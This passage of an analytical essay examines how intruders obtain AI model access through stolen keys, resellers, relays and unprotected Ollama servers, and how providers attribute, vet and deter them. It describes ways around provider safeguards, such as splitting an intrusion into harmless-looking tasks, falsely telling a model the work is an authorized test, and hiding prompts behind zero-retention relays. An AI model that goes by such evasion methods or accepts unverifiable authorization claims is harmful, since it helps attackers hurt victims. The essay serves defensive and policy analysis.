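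In the first round of tests, four relays also returned tool calls in response to requests that prohibited them. None did in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues couldn't see where the instruction had been lost. If Alice's planner used its model through such a relay, a limit it placed in a request might not reach the model, so the firm would need to enforce the limit in its own software.

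### A model with no account at all

An operator can also find a model that requires no login. Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own computer, accepts requests from anyone who can reach it unless the owner adds protection. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet.

Clark's team at the security company Sysdig watched someone use one of them on 12 June 2026. For about eight and a half hours, a program sent the model requests covering the stages of a break-in, from identifying a server's software to extracting passwords. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so the team could see how it worked. The instructions repeatedly described the work as an authorized test, a claim the model had no way to check.

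All the targets were on private practice networks and the operator was still adding features, so Clark describes the tool as under development and leaves open whether its purpose was legitimate. Using someone else's server without permission is illegal either way. Between March and May, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy AI servers to power offensive tools, including two automated penetration testing frameworks.

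In Sysdig's case, the only leads were home internet addresses in India; there was no account, key or invoice to investigate. At most, the server's owner would have noticed that the machine was busier. Anyone who runs such a server can prevent this by requiring a login. Model providers' remedies apply only to accounts on their own services.

### Short-lived keys bound to a machine

Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones and tying all traffic to a verified machine identity. The company behind Unit 42 sells products for this, but the reasoning is sound. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is three and a half days for a seven-day key and half an hour for a one-hour key. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless they could also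 get the replacement key.

Giving a key a short lifetime is not enough, because resellers can exploit it within minutes. DPoP can also bind the key to a machine, so a copy taken from a container or an app is useless elsewhere.

These measures fail when the thief still has access to the account or system that issues keys. Unit 42 warns that someone with a stolen developer account can create new ones. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates did much the same in victims' systems, and so kept their access after the victims changed their keys.

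The measures also don't stop an operator who opened the account himself, under his own name or a false one, because his keys are properly bound to his own machine. A reseller can likewise bind its accounts' keys to its own server and keep serving customers from there. The people most likely to struggle with the measures are students and small organisations that run a script on a laptop and have no platform to vouch for the machine.

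### Spending limits

A spending limit is an easy way to reduce the damage from a stolen key. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a thief would need almost three years to run up a $1 million bill. Alerts about unusual use also let the owner learn of the theft sooner.

But a spending limit applies to all use of a key, whoever is using it. Suppose a firm usually spends $100 a day and sets its limit at $200. A thief can spend the other $100 without exceeding the limit, and a thief with 20 such keys can spend $2,000 a day. GTG-50029's rotation would have suited this approach. According to Unit 42, a thief who controls a developer account can remove the limit and switch off the alerts.

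An operator who pays for his own account can stay within its limit or open another, and a reseller can add accounts to its pool. The limit can also interrupt honest users' work. If news of a serious flaw breaks in the evening and Alice's firm has to check all its servers overnight, its agents may reach the limit halfway through.

### Identity checks at sign-up

According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic verifies people by asking for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic requires the check for "a few use cases", not for everyone who opens an account. Signs that an account has been resold or is being used from an unsupported country can also trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

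These checks make mass registration much harder. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, set up with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The move would have been slower and more expensive if every replacement account had needed a convincing document and a live face.

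An attacker can take control of a verified session even when the identity check is genuine. GTG-50020 sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed a real identity check. The victims passed using their own documents, and the actor captured the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that this actor got Claude accounts this way, but the method could work against any service that treats a verified session as proof of who is using it.

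A check at sign-up also can't detect a later theft, because the account's real owner has already passed it. When a company signs up, the check may not cover individual users. An analyst pointed out in IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's check for its API at the time verified the organisation, not each person in it. A reseller's customers never face the check, because the reseller, or the person whose account was stolen, has already passed it.

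Verification is most useful when an operator opens an account with his own documents, because it gives investigators a real name. It also excludes people who have only a digital ID, an expired passport or a temporary paper document, and anyone unwilling to provide a photo of their face. Some of them will go to resellers, and their legitimate traffic will make an intruder's requests harder to find in the resellers' pools.

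### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic more strictly check people who want the companies' models to refuse fewer security requests. The terms below come from OpenAI's pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and were in effect at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Some of the conditions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key |
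| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Further approval and a list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; new API keys at least every seven days, and no static keys from 15 December |
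| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorized penetration tests | At most 75 users, background checks, evidence of experience |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | At most 25 users, review in collaboration with the US government |

For the models they cover, these programmes address all four routes better than the other remedies do. An operator who applies in his own name has to explain his work, and one with false documents also has to invent a professional history to reach the higher tiers. A copied key for GPT-6 Cyber works only from listed addresses. OpenAI prohibits resale and proxying, and Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm can use its access to serve customers.

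Vetting controls who may use a model with fewer refusals, but intruders can use the ordinary versions, which remain open to everyone else. An operator who has split an intrusion into harmless-looking tasks may not need fewer refusals. All the intrusions in Anthropic's September report relied on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

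The programmes exclude many honest people. Individuals can't apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing, however skilled they are. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds reasons for refusal that an applicant can't easily change, such as the legal environment in its country or a customer base of mainly military or police organisations. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it apologised after a fault in its verification process led it to remove some individual users' access.

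Alice's firm could apply for Red Team Access if it has its own testing team. It would have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't say that it checks this approval for each server, so the firm's confirmation can't replace the owner's signed permit.

Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A thief who took over a vetted tester's session would get fewer refusals and be harder to detect, because the provider expects that account to look for ways into other computers.

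## How are split-up intrusions traced to accounts and operators?

Attribution means identifying the account, operator and sponsor behind an activity. Stolen and resold accounts already make this hard, because the name in a provider's records may be a victim's. When an operator splits an attack into small tasks, investigators also have to recognize that the tasks are part of the same attack.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin points out that "who is responsible?" can mean which machine, which person at the keyboard, or which party is ultimately to blame. In his example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has taken over. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service.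 The friend complained about activity at the San Francisco facility, but neither of them mentioned hacking. Even someone who knew all of this would have to judge whether Russia was responsible.

### From a request to a sponsor

An intruder who uses a commercial AI model leaves more of a trail than George did, because the model provider receives every request and knows which account sent it. Investigators can start with that account and work towards its operator.

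| Step | Typical evidence | Who holds it | Main doubt |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Request | The prompt, the tool calls, the traffic they cause | Model provider, victim | It may look harmless alone |
| Session | Conversation history, login, network address | Model provider | One job may run in many sessions |
| Account | Sign-up details, keys, payments | Model provider, payment company | A thief or a reseller's customer may be using it |
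| Group of accounts | Shared addresses, cards, instructions, timing, targets | Model provider, cloud hosts | A reseller may connect strangers |
| Operator | Aliases, personal details, server rental records, seized devices | Model provider, cloud hosts, police | An alias may not lead to a person |
| Sponsor | Choice of targets, links to earlier campaigns, secret intelligence | Security companies, governments | A state may benefit without having given an order |

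Nobody holds all of this evidence. The victim's logs usually lead to a rented server, and only the hosting company knows who rented it. US investigators can subpoena an internet company to find out who had a certain IP address, but Lin notes that the company may have deleted its logs or may share one address among many customers. If the next computer is abroad, investigators may need another government's help. Governments also have their own sources, such as monitoring equipment already placed in an adversary's networks. Such equipment reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

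The model provider may not even have the prompts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a research platform that hid its requests by sending them through a service with "zero data retention", meaning that nobody stores the content.

Confidence usually falls at each step. Suppose investigators are 99% sure which account sent a request, 90% sure that it belongs to a certain group of accounts, 80% sure who runs the group, and 60% sure who sponsors that person. If each conclusion depends on the one before, the probability that all of them are right is:

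0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

Investigators don't always need to identify the person behind an attack. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) explains that defenders need only the addresses of the attacking machines to stop a flood of traffic against a website. Prosecutors need to identify a person, but they can do so later. A model provider can likewise ban an account without knowing who uses it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows".

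### How providers join separate requests

Suppose an intruder splits an attack on Alice's firm into ten tasks and sends them through four accounts. The provider has several ways to discover the connection.

Split-up activity is often easiest to trace through shared infrastructure. Anthropic investigated about 70 news websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Someone had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment. Investigators traced the sites to one operator account and then to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but couldn't confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

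Payment details can link accounts that use different network addresses. Reused instructions can also link them, because agents need lasting instructions and operators rarely rewrite them. In several influence campaigns, Anthropic found instruction files that reappeared almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Timing also helps link accounts when several start and stop together.

The target may be the most useful clue for tracing a split intrusion. An intruder can change cards and addresses between tasks, but all ten tasks still concern Alice's firm. This clue works well for an obscure server but badly for a famous company, because many unrelated people scan famous companies every day.

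Each clue changes the odds that two accounts have the same operator. If O₀ is the odds before any clue, and Lᵢ is how many times likelier clue i is with one operator than with two, then:

O = O₀ × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose the odds that two random accounts share an operator are 1 to 100,000. If a shared payment card multiplies those odds by 10,000 and an identical instruction file multiplies them by 1,000, the result is 100 to 1 in favour of a single operator. But multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the clues are independent. If a reseller pays for both accounts and its software adds the same instructions to every request, the file adds almost no evidence beyond the card, and the card identifies only the reseller.

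An investigator could realistically mistake several operators for one. Anthropic examined an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research and found that a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers was behind it. One pool of accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anyone who treated that pool as a single operator would have blamed one company for another's requests.

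### Linking 24,000 accounts

The largest public examples of linking accounts to their operators involve companies accused of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to use it on Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

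The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily produce. The individual prompts also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

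Different evidence identified each company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and details attached to the requests led to specific researchers. Similar details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of requests from MiniMax with that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

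The resellers had built their networks to survive bans. One managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against them all together for this reason, but the problem has still grown. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies.

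Outsiders can't inspect the request details behind these accusations, but there is some corroboration. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In the week of Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

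Copying is easier to trace than intrusion because a company that wants training data needs huge numbers of similar answers, and the repetition exposes it. An intruder may need only a few dozen tasks, each different from the last. So success against 24,000 copying accounts is weak evidence that a provider would connect the ten tasks aimed at Alice's firm.

### Does skill reveal the sponsor?

Once investigators have grouped the accounts, they look for the people behind them. They have long treated skill as a clue, because a broad and polished operation suggested a state with a large staff. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give reasons to doubt that inference in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.

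The three, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-resourced group.

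They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with this score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of its variation. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score almost as weakly (r = 0.28). The group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how GTG-1002 had agents chain the techniques together.

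A better marker was lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used AI for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The study is limited as evidence about attribution because it covers only people Anthropic caught and uses a score the company designed itself. It also counts every account as one actor, so someone with five accounts could appear five times, while a reseller's many customers could appear only once. The results don't compare state-sponsored accounts with criminal ones. Anthropic goes further in its September report, concluding that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. It bases this on cases in which a lone hacktivist, criminals and a state espionage operator all ran campaigns of similar breadth.

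### GTG-10007: known operators, unknown sponsor

Another case in the September report shows how much a provider can learn about the people behind an operation. Anthropic traced the operation it calls GTG-10007 to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

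The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. A lead agent divided reconnaissance among many subagents, and the operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government material on a schedule.

Anthropic calls this espionage but names no sponsor, and the evidence for state sponsorship is mixed. The collected material matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but the operators carried out break-ins by hand only against victims inside China. The evidence is consistent with students working for a state contractor or students gaining experience to get hired by one.

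The public can check very little of this. Anthropic doesn't name the students, their university or the victims, and it doesn't explain how it learned about the internship and the interviews. One guess is that the students gave the AI model these details themselves, as people often do when, for example, they ask for help with a CV. Anthropic's account also doesn't list network addresses or files that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the names of two students whom no court has convicted, but withholding them means that readers have to trust Anthropic.

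News coverage doesn't add independent evidence, and it can make a claim sound firmer than it did in the original source. CyberScoop reported that two undergraduates ran the operation, whereas Anthropic had identified two students among several operators.

### GTG-20006: a likely sponsor, an unknown operator

For GTG-20006, Anthropic has only one operator's alias, "JackPoterz", used by a Russian speaker, but it has much more evidence about the sponsor. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, military bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

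Part of that reporting concerns hotel Wi-Fi. The group broke into companies that run guest networks and redirected travellers to fake Microsoft pages and malware. The security company ReliaQuest described the campaign in July 2026 in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, and Microsoft described it later that month in *CaptiveCrunch*.

All four web domains and all three network addresses on ReliaQuest's list also appear on Microsoft's. Capraro and colleagues were highly confident that one actor ran the four domains, because the registration details matched and several of the domains appeared within seconds of each other in victims' browsing sessions.

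The teams disagreed about the sponsor. ReliaQuest found the methods similar to those of APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence, but declined to attribute the campaign because similar methods are weaker evidence than shared servers or code. Microsoft acknowledged the same resemblance but attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which belongs to a different Russian agency. Its published reasons are also mostly similarities, in how the group tricked people into approving logins, how it copied their email and whom it targeted. Microsoft may have unpublished evidence.

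Outsiders can check the lower steps in this case. Any firm can search its logs for the published domains, addresses and file fingerprints, and ReliaQuest's findings support Microsoft's account of the infrastructure. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the Claude accounts belonged to the same people, who JackPoterz is, or what the two governments know about the SVR. The sources also aren't fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so some of the public reporting that Anthropic later cites may rest on Anthropic's own evidence.

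The two cases also show that investigators don't have to take the steps in order. They can recognise a sponsor from its targets and earlier campaigns without learning the operator's name, and then the multiplication above doesn't apply.

### What a shared root identifier would add

Most of this work would be unnecessary if every request carried an accurate identifier for the root of its delegation chain. Comparing a million accounts with one another means checking about 500 billion pairs. Even a rule that wrongly matched only one pair in a billion would produce 500 false matches. The provider could instead sort the requests by that identifier, and the intruder's ten tasks would appear together whichever accounts had sent them.

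It would also help providers tell people apart. If the relay with a dozen customers passed on a different root for each, a provider could ban one without cutting off the others.

But an intruder who runs his own planner can start a new root for each task, as he can with audit records. The provider would then have to connect the four accounts by their cards, timing and targets, as it does now.

A stolen root causes a different error. The thief's requests carry the same identifier as the owner's, so sorting by identifier groups them together, and the provider needs the older clues to separate them.

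The identifier also fails when an operator spreads the job over several providers. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio, ran a network of more than 20 dating apps in which most of the profiles were secretly AI. Claude wrote the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the human staff, and a third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic notes that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Even if the studio had used one accurate identifier throughout, each provider would have needed the others' records to connect the activity.

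Clark and Landau reached a similar conclusion about an older proposal to attach a personal identifier to every packet of internet traffic, like a licence plate. They argued that it would not deter sophisticated attackers, who break into one computer and use it to attack the next, and that it would damage privacy and free expression. They wanted researchers to concentrate on tracing attacks that pass through several machines.

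### Sharing between providers

AI companies have begun to exchange some of the missing records through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing* page. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect copying of their models.

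*The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director, lists only six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese developers, resellers and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines are outside the Forum. If an intruder sends half his tasks to a non-member, the members can see only the rest.

Companies also tend to start sharing information after one of them has found something. Anthropic told the other providers about GTG-15001 once it understood the scheme. To discover a split attack, providers would have to compare requests that none of them yet finds suspicious. They could exchange only digests of the domain names that customers' agents scan, to find matches without either side handing over its list. But domain names are easy to guess, so a provider could compute the digest for Alice's firm and learn whether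 a competitor's customer was testing the firm's servers.

Even a quick warning to others may not keep an operator out for long. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform that hid its requests, then worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and governments. But the platform's operator regained access within days.

Companies that share threat data also want protection from lawsuits. In the United States, a 2015 law provides it, but a stopgap measure keeps that law in force only until 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection extended to 2035. A long-term renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's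 *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

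## Does being identified deter operators beyond the reach of the law?

Suppose several AI providers pool their records and work out who attacked Alice's firm. If the operator lives in a country that won't arrest him, the police can do little with his name. A better record of who asked for what will deter him only if being identified has consequences for him other than prison.

### Punishment and denial

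The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, defines deterrence as making people believe that they will lose more from an action than they expect to gain. A government can threaten to punish attackers afterwards, or it can deny them success by making attacks too difficult to be worth trying. Only punishment requires identifying the attacker, because a server's defences work the same way whoever is attacking. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but not every military or intelligence agency of a major power.

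Nye also describes two broader influences, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that attackers would suffer from their own attack, as China would if it damaged the US economy, on which its growth partly depends. It has less effect on North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. Norms work by harming the attacker's reputation, so other countries need at least some idea of who was responsible.

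Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. They can deny an attack, but they can't be sure how much investigators know. Delegation records could therefore deter an attacker who overestimates what they reveal, but might not deter one who has never heard of them.

### A simple model

Lampson's burglar weighed the loot against the punishment and the chance of suffering it. An intruder also has to pay for access, and may fail, so he goes ahead if:

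sV > A + pC

V is the value of a successful attack, s is the chance of success, and A is the cost of access to models, accounts and servers. C is what the operator would lose if someone identified him, and p is the chance of that happening. Denial lowers s or raises A, while delegation records mainly raise p.

The amounts below are invented, in thousands of dollars, and only illustrate the reasoning.

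| Operator | Expected gain (sV) | Access (A) | Penalty (C) | Total cost if p = 10% | Total cost if p = 80% |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| State officer who stays at home | 500 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Criminal who travels abroad | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 810 |
| Hacktivist in the victim's country | 50 | 1 | 400 | 41 | 321 |

At a 10% chance of being identified, all three go ahead. At 80%, the criminal and the hacktivist stop, but the officer continues. The criminal's break-even point is (200 − 10) / 1,000, or 19%, and the hacktivist's is about 12%. The same calculation gives 960% for the officer, so even certain identification would not stop him.

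Identification can still deter the officer when defences are good. If they cut his expected gain from 500 to 50, he would go ahead at a 10% chance of identification, when his total cost is 25, but not at 80%, when it is 60.

The model is least reliable for hacktivists, whose motive isn't money. A hacktivist who wants fame might even count a public accusation as part of the reward.

### What the officer can lose

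The officer won't go to prison, so his penalty of 50 consists of banned accounts, lost weeks, tools that defenders now recognise, and embarrassment for his government. Only the embarrassment requires anyone to identify the state behind him. Nye points out that victims can publish an attacker's code without knowing who he is, so that software companies can fix the flaws it exploits. This is expensive for an attacker who paid for flaws that nobody else knew about.

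AI is making exposed tools easier to replace. GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group that broke into hotel Wi-Fi, had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic warns that capable groups could now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

But the group used Claude to replace its tools, so a ban sets it back more than it would spies who rebuild their malware by hand. The setback lasts until the group gets another account or model.

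### Charging hackers who stay at home

Much of the evidence on naming state-linked hackers comes from the United States. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 24 US criminal cases since 2014 against 93 foreign nationals with known or suspected links to a state. Police had arrested 6% of those charged. Hinck and Maurer found no US ally that had publicly brought similar charges.

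Even catching a state's hackers doesn't always lead to a trial. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence intercepted four Russian officers during an operation and expelled them. The Dutch prime minister defended the expulsion by saying it wasn't a criminal inquiry. US prosecutors charged the four that October.

Ordinary cybercriminals, like state-backed hackers, can be out of reach. The Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) counted 39 US indictments of absent defendants since 2014, 25 of them against ordinary cybercriminals.

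The low arrest rate doesn't prove that charges fail to deter, because it leaves out people who decided not to start hacking. Charges also have consequences short of prison. The accused can't safely visit countries that might hand them over to the United States, and an intelligence service may not want to employ someone whose name is public. After several governments named a group of Russian military intelligence officers, outside investigators used the names to find 305 suspected colleagues in a vehicle registration list.

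Still, Hinck and Maurer conclude that the charges did not appear to harm adversaries enough to make them stop. According to TechTarget, the security company CrowdStrike saw no sign in 2019 that the groups named in indictments were slowing down. That is evidence against a large effect, but nobody knows how active the groups would have been without the charges.

Charges can also make later identification harder. Hinck and Maurer suggest that hackers who fear exposure may take stricter precautions. In the model, these precautions increase the effort needed to gain access now but lower the chance of identification next time.

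### Did naming work against China in 2015?

The strongest evidence that naming operators deters them comes from a dispute that began in May 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, US officials signaled that they were considering sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for economic advantage.

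Nye thinks the public accusation and the threat of sanctions together changed China's stated policy, and perhaps its behaviour. *Attribution by indictment*, a legal analysis of the case, cites reports that Chinese theft of trade secrets declined after 2014, but finds the cause unclear and the early declarations of success premature. By late 2018 the agreement had broken down, according to Hinck and Maurer, and US prosecutors were bringing new charges of economic espionage.

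The charges, the threat of sanctions and the preparations for the summit overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline. Also, companies can report only the thefts they discover, so reports would have fallen in the same way if hackers had learned to hide better.

It is similarly unclear whether US warnings deterred Russian hacking during the 2016 election. In September, President Obama reportedly warned President Putin about the hacking, and the US government sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. The hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals, which would also explain the slowdown.

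### The i-Soon charges

In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals. Eight were leaders or employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon, and two were police officers accused of giving it assignments. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, report that i-Soon billed the Chinese government roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The company sometimes chose its own targets and tried to sell the results. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a "smear".

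The other two defendants faced charges over a separate campaign for profit, whose targets included the US Treasury. The Treasury announced sanctions, and the State Department offered rewards worth millions of dollars for information. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) reported that the Treasury had already sanctioned one of these two defendants in January. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department* reported that none of the 12 was in custody when the charges became public.

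i-Soon was struggling by then, but the charges weren't the cause. Someone had leaked its internal documents a year earlier, and it had since cut staff and moved offices. Any study of what the charges did to the company would have to separate their effect from that of the leak.

The case also exposes the model's assumption that the person who decides on an attack is the one punished for it. A ministry received the stolen email, but its contractor faced most of the charges. Tucker and Kang quote an analyst who thinks Chinese agencies regard a company like i-Soon as "disposable". An agency that can hire another contractor loses little when prosecutors name the first. The charges would affect the agency more if contractors demanded more money for the risk, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

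### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that collected AI service keys customers had left exposed online, altered what the services would do, and resold the stolen access with instructions for making harmful images. Many of the images were sexual depictions of celebrities, made without their consent. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members developed the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and others used them.

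In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. After the case became public in January, members speculated about who the defendants were and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. In March it referred the case to US and British law enforcement and to Europol, according to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*.

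Microsoft describes the effect on the group as a "powerful deterrent". Its published evidence consists of chat messages and emails, which show members were worried and no longer trusted one another. It gave no figures for how many stopped. Some went silent, but they may have moved to a channel Microsoft wasn't watching.

The outcome so far is modest. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases whose latest entry is from June 2026, mentions seized domains for Storm-2139 but no arrests. In another case on the list, investigations into RaccoonO365, which sold kits for stealing passwords, did lead to arrests in Nigeria in December 2025. In a third, an Egyptian court in February 2026 sentenced members of a similar business, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison.

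Operators outside the United States are therefore still within reach of the law if the local police will act, so a defendant in Britain has more to fear than one in Iran.

Naming people who will never come to court also has risks. Google sued the operators of Glupteba, a network of infected computers, although they were based in Russia. According to Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, the operators tried to use the lawsuit to learn about Google's defences. The court ruled against them by default and penalised them for trying to mislead it.

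### Taking away websites and servers

The court let Microsoft seize Storm-2139's website before anyone had named a defendant. Such seizures are a form of denial, and their effects are easier to measure than the effects of an accusation.

Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale to other criminals. Microsoft saw sign-ups fall by about 60% immediately after a seizure in December 2023. The drop roughly matched the share of sign-ups Microsoft judged abusive, which makes coincidence unlikely. The group then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

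Microsoft has also pursued pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for authorized security testing that many intruders use. After the first seizures in 2023, it sent more than 238,000 complaints to hosting companies. The average number of servers controlling the pirated copies fell by 68%, and their average life fell from 49 days to 18. But in March 2025 the number of servers began to rise again, most sharply in China. Seizures delay intruders, but defenders have to keep repeating them.

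### Other uses for a name

Identification can help other people even if it doesn't deter the operator. A provider that knows who was behind a banned account is more likely to recognise him when he opens another. If its records show which organisations he was targeting, it can warn them. Published charges also describe hackers' methods in detail, which helps other firms search their own systems for signs of the same methods.

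Companies that sell hacking tools are often easier for the law to reach than their customers. The United States has restricted federal purchases from such companies and banned some of them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* says these measures have significantly hurt some firms' income, though it gives no figures. Governments can act against a supplier in this way only if they know whose tools an intruder used.

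Diplomats also need to know which government to approach. Microsoft argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to deter politically motivated attacks, and wants governments to publicly attribute attacks more regularly. Hinck and Maurer add that once a country routinely charges foreign hackers, its silence about an attack may look like acceptance.

Public accusations are slow, however, and can reveal how investigators work. US prosecutors didn't charge Russian officers over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party until the summer of 2018. Many experts doubted the US accusation that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures until a leak indicated that the US had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more credible but exposed a valuable source.

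Courts often can't use secret intelligence, and governments don't want to disclose it. Delegation records could help, because a model provider's logs and a signed record from an uninvolved company are easier to present in public, provided the operator didn't create the record.

### Switching to another route

An operator who fears identification can change how he gets access instead of giving up. In the model, an 80% chance of identification stopped the criminal who travels. Suppose stolen or resold access raises his cost from 10 to 30 but brings the chance of identification back to 10%. His total cost is then 130, still below his expected gain of 200, so he goes ahead.

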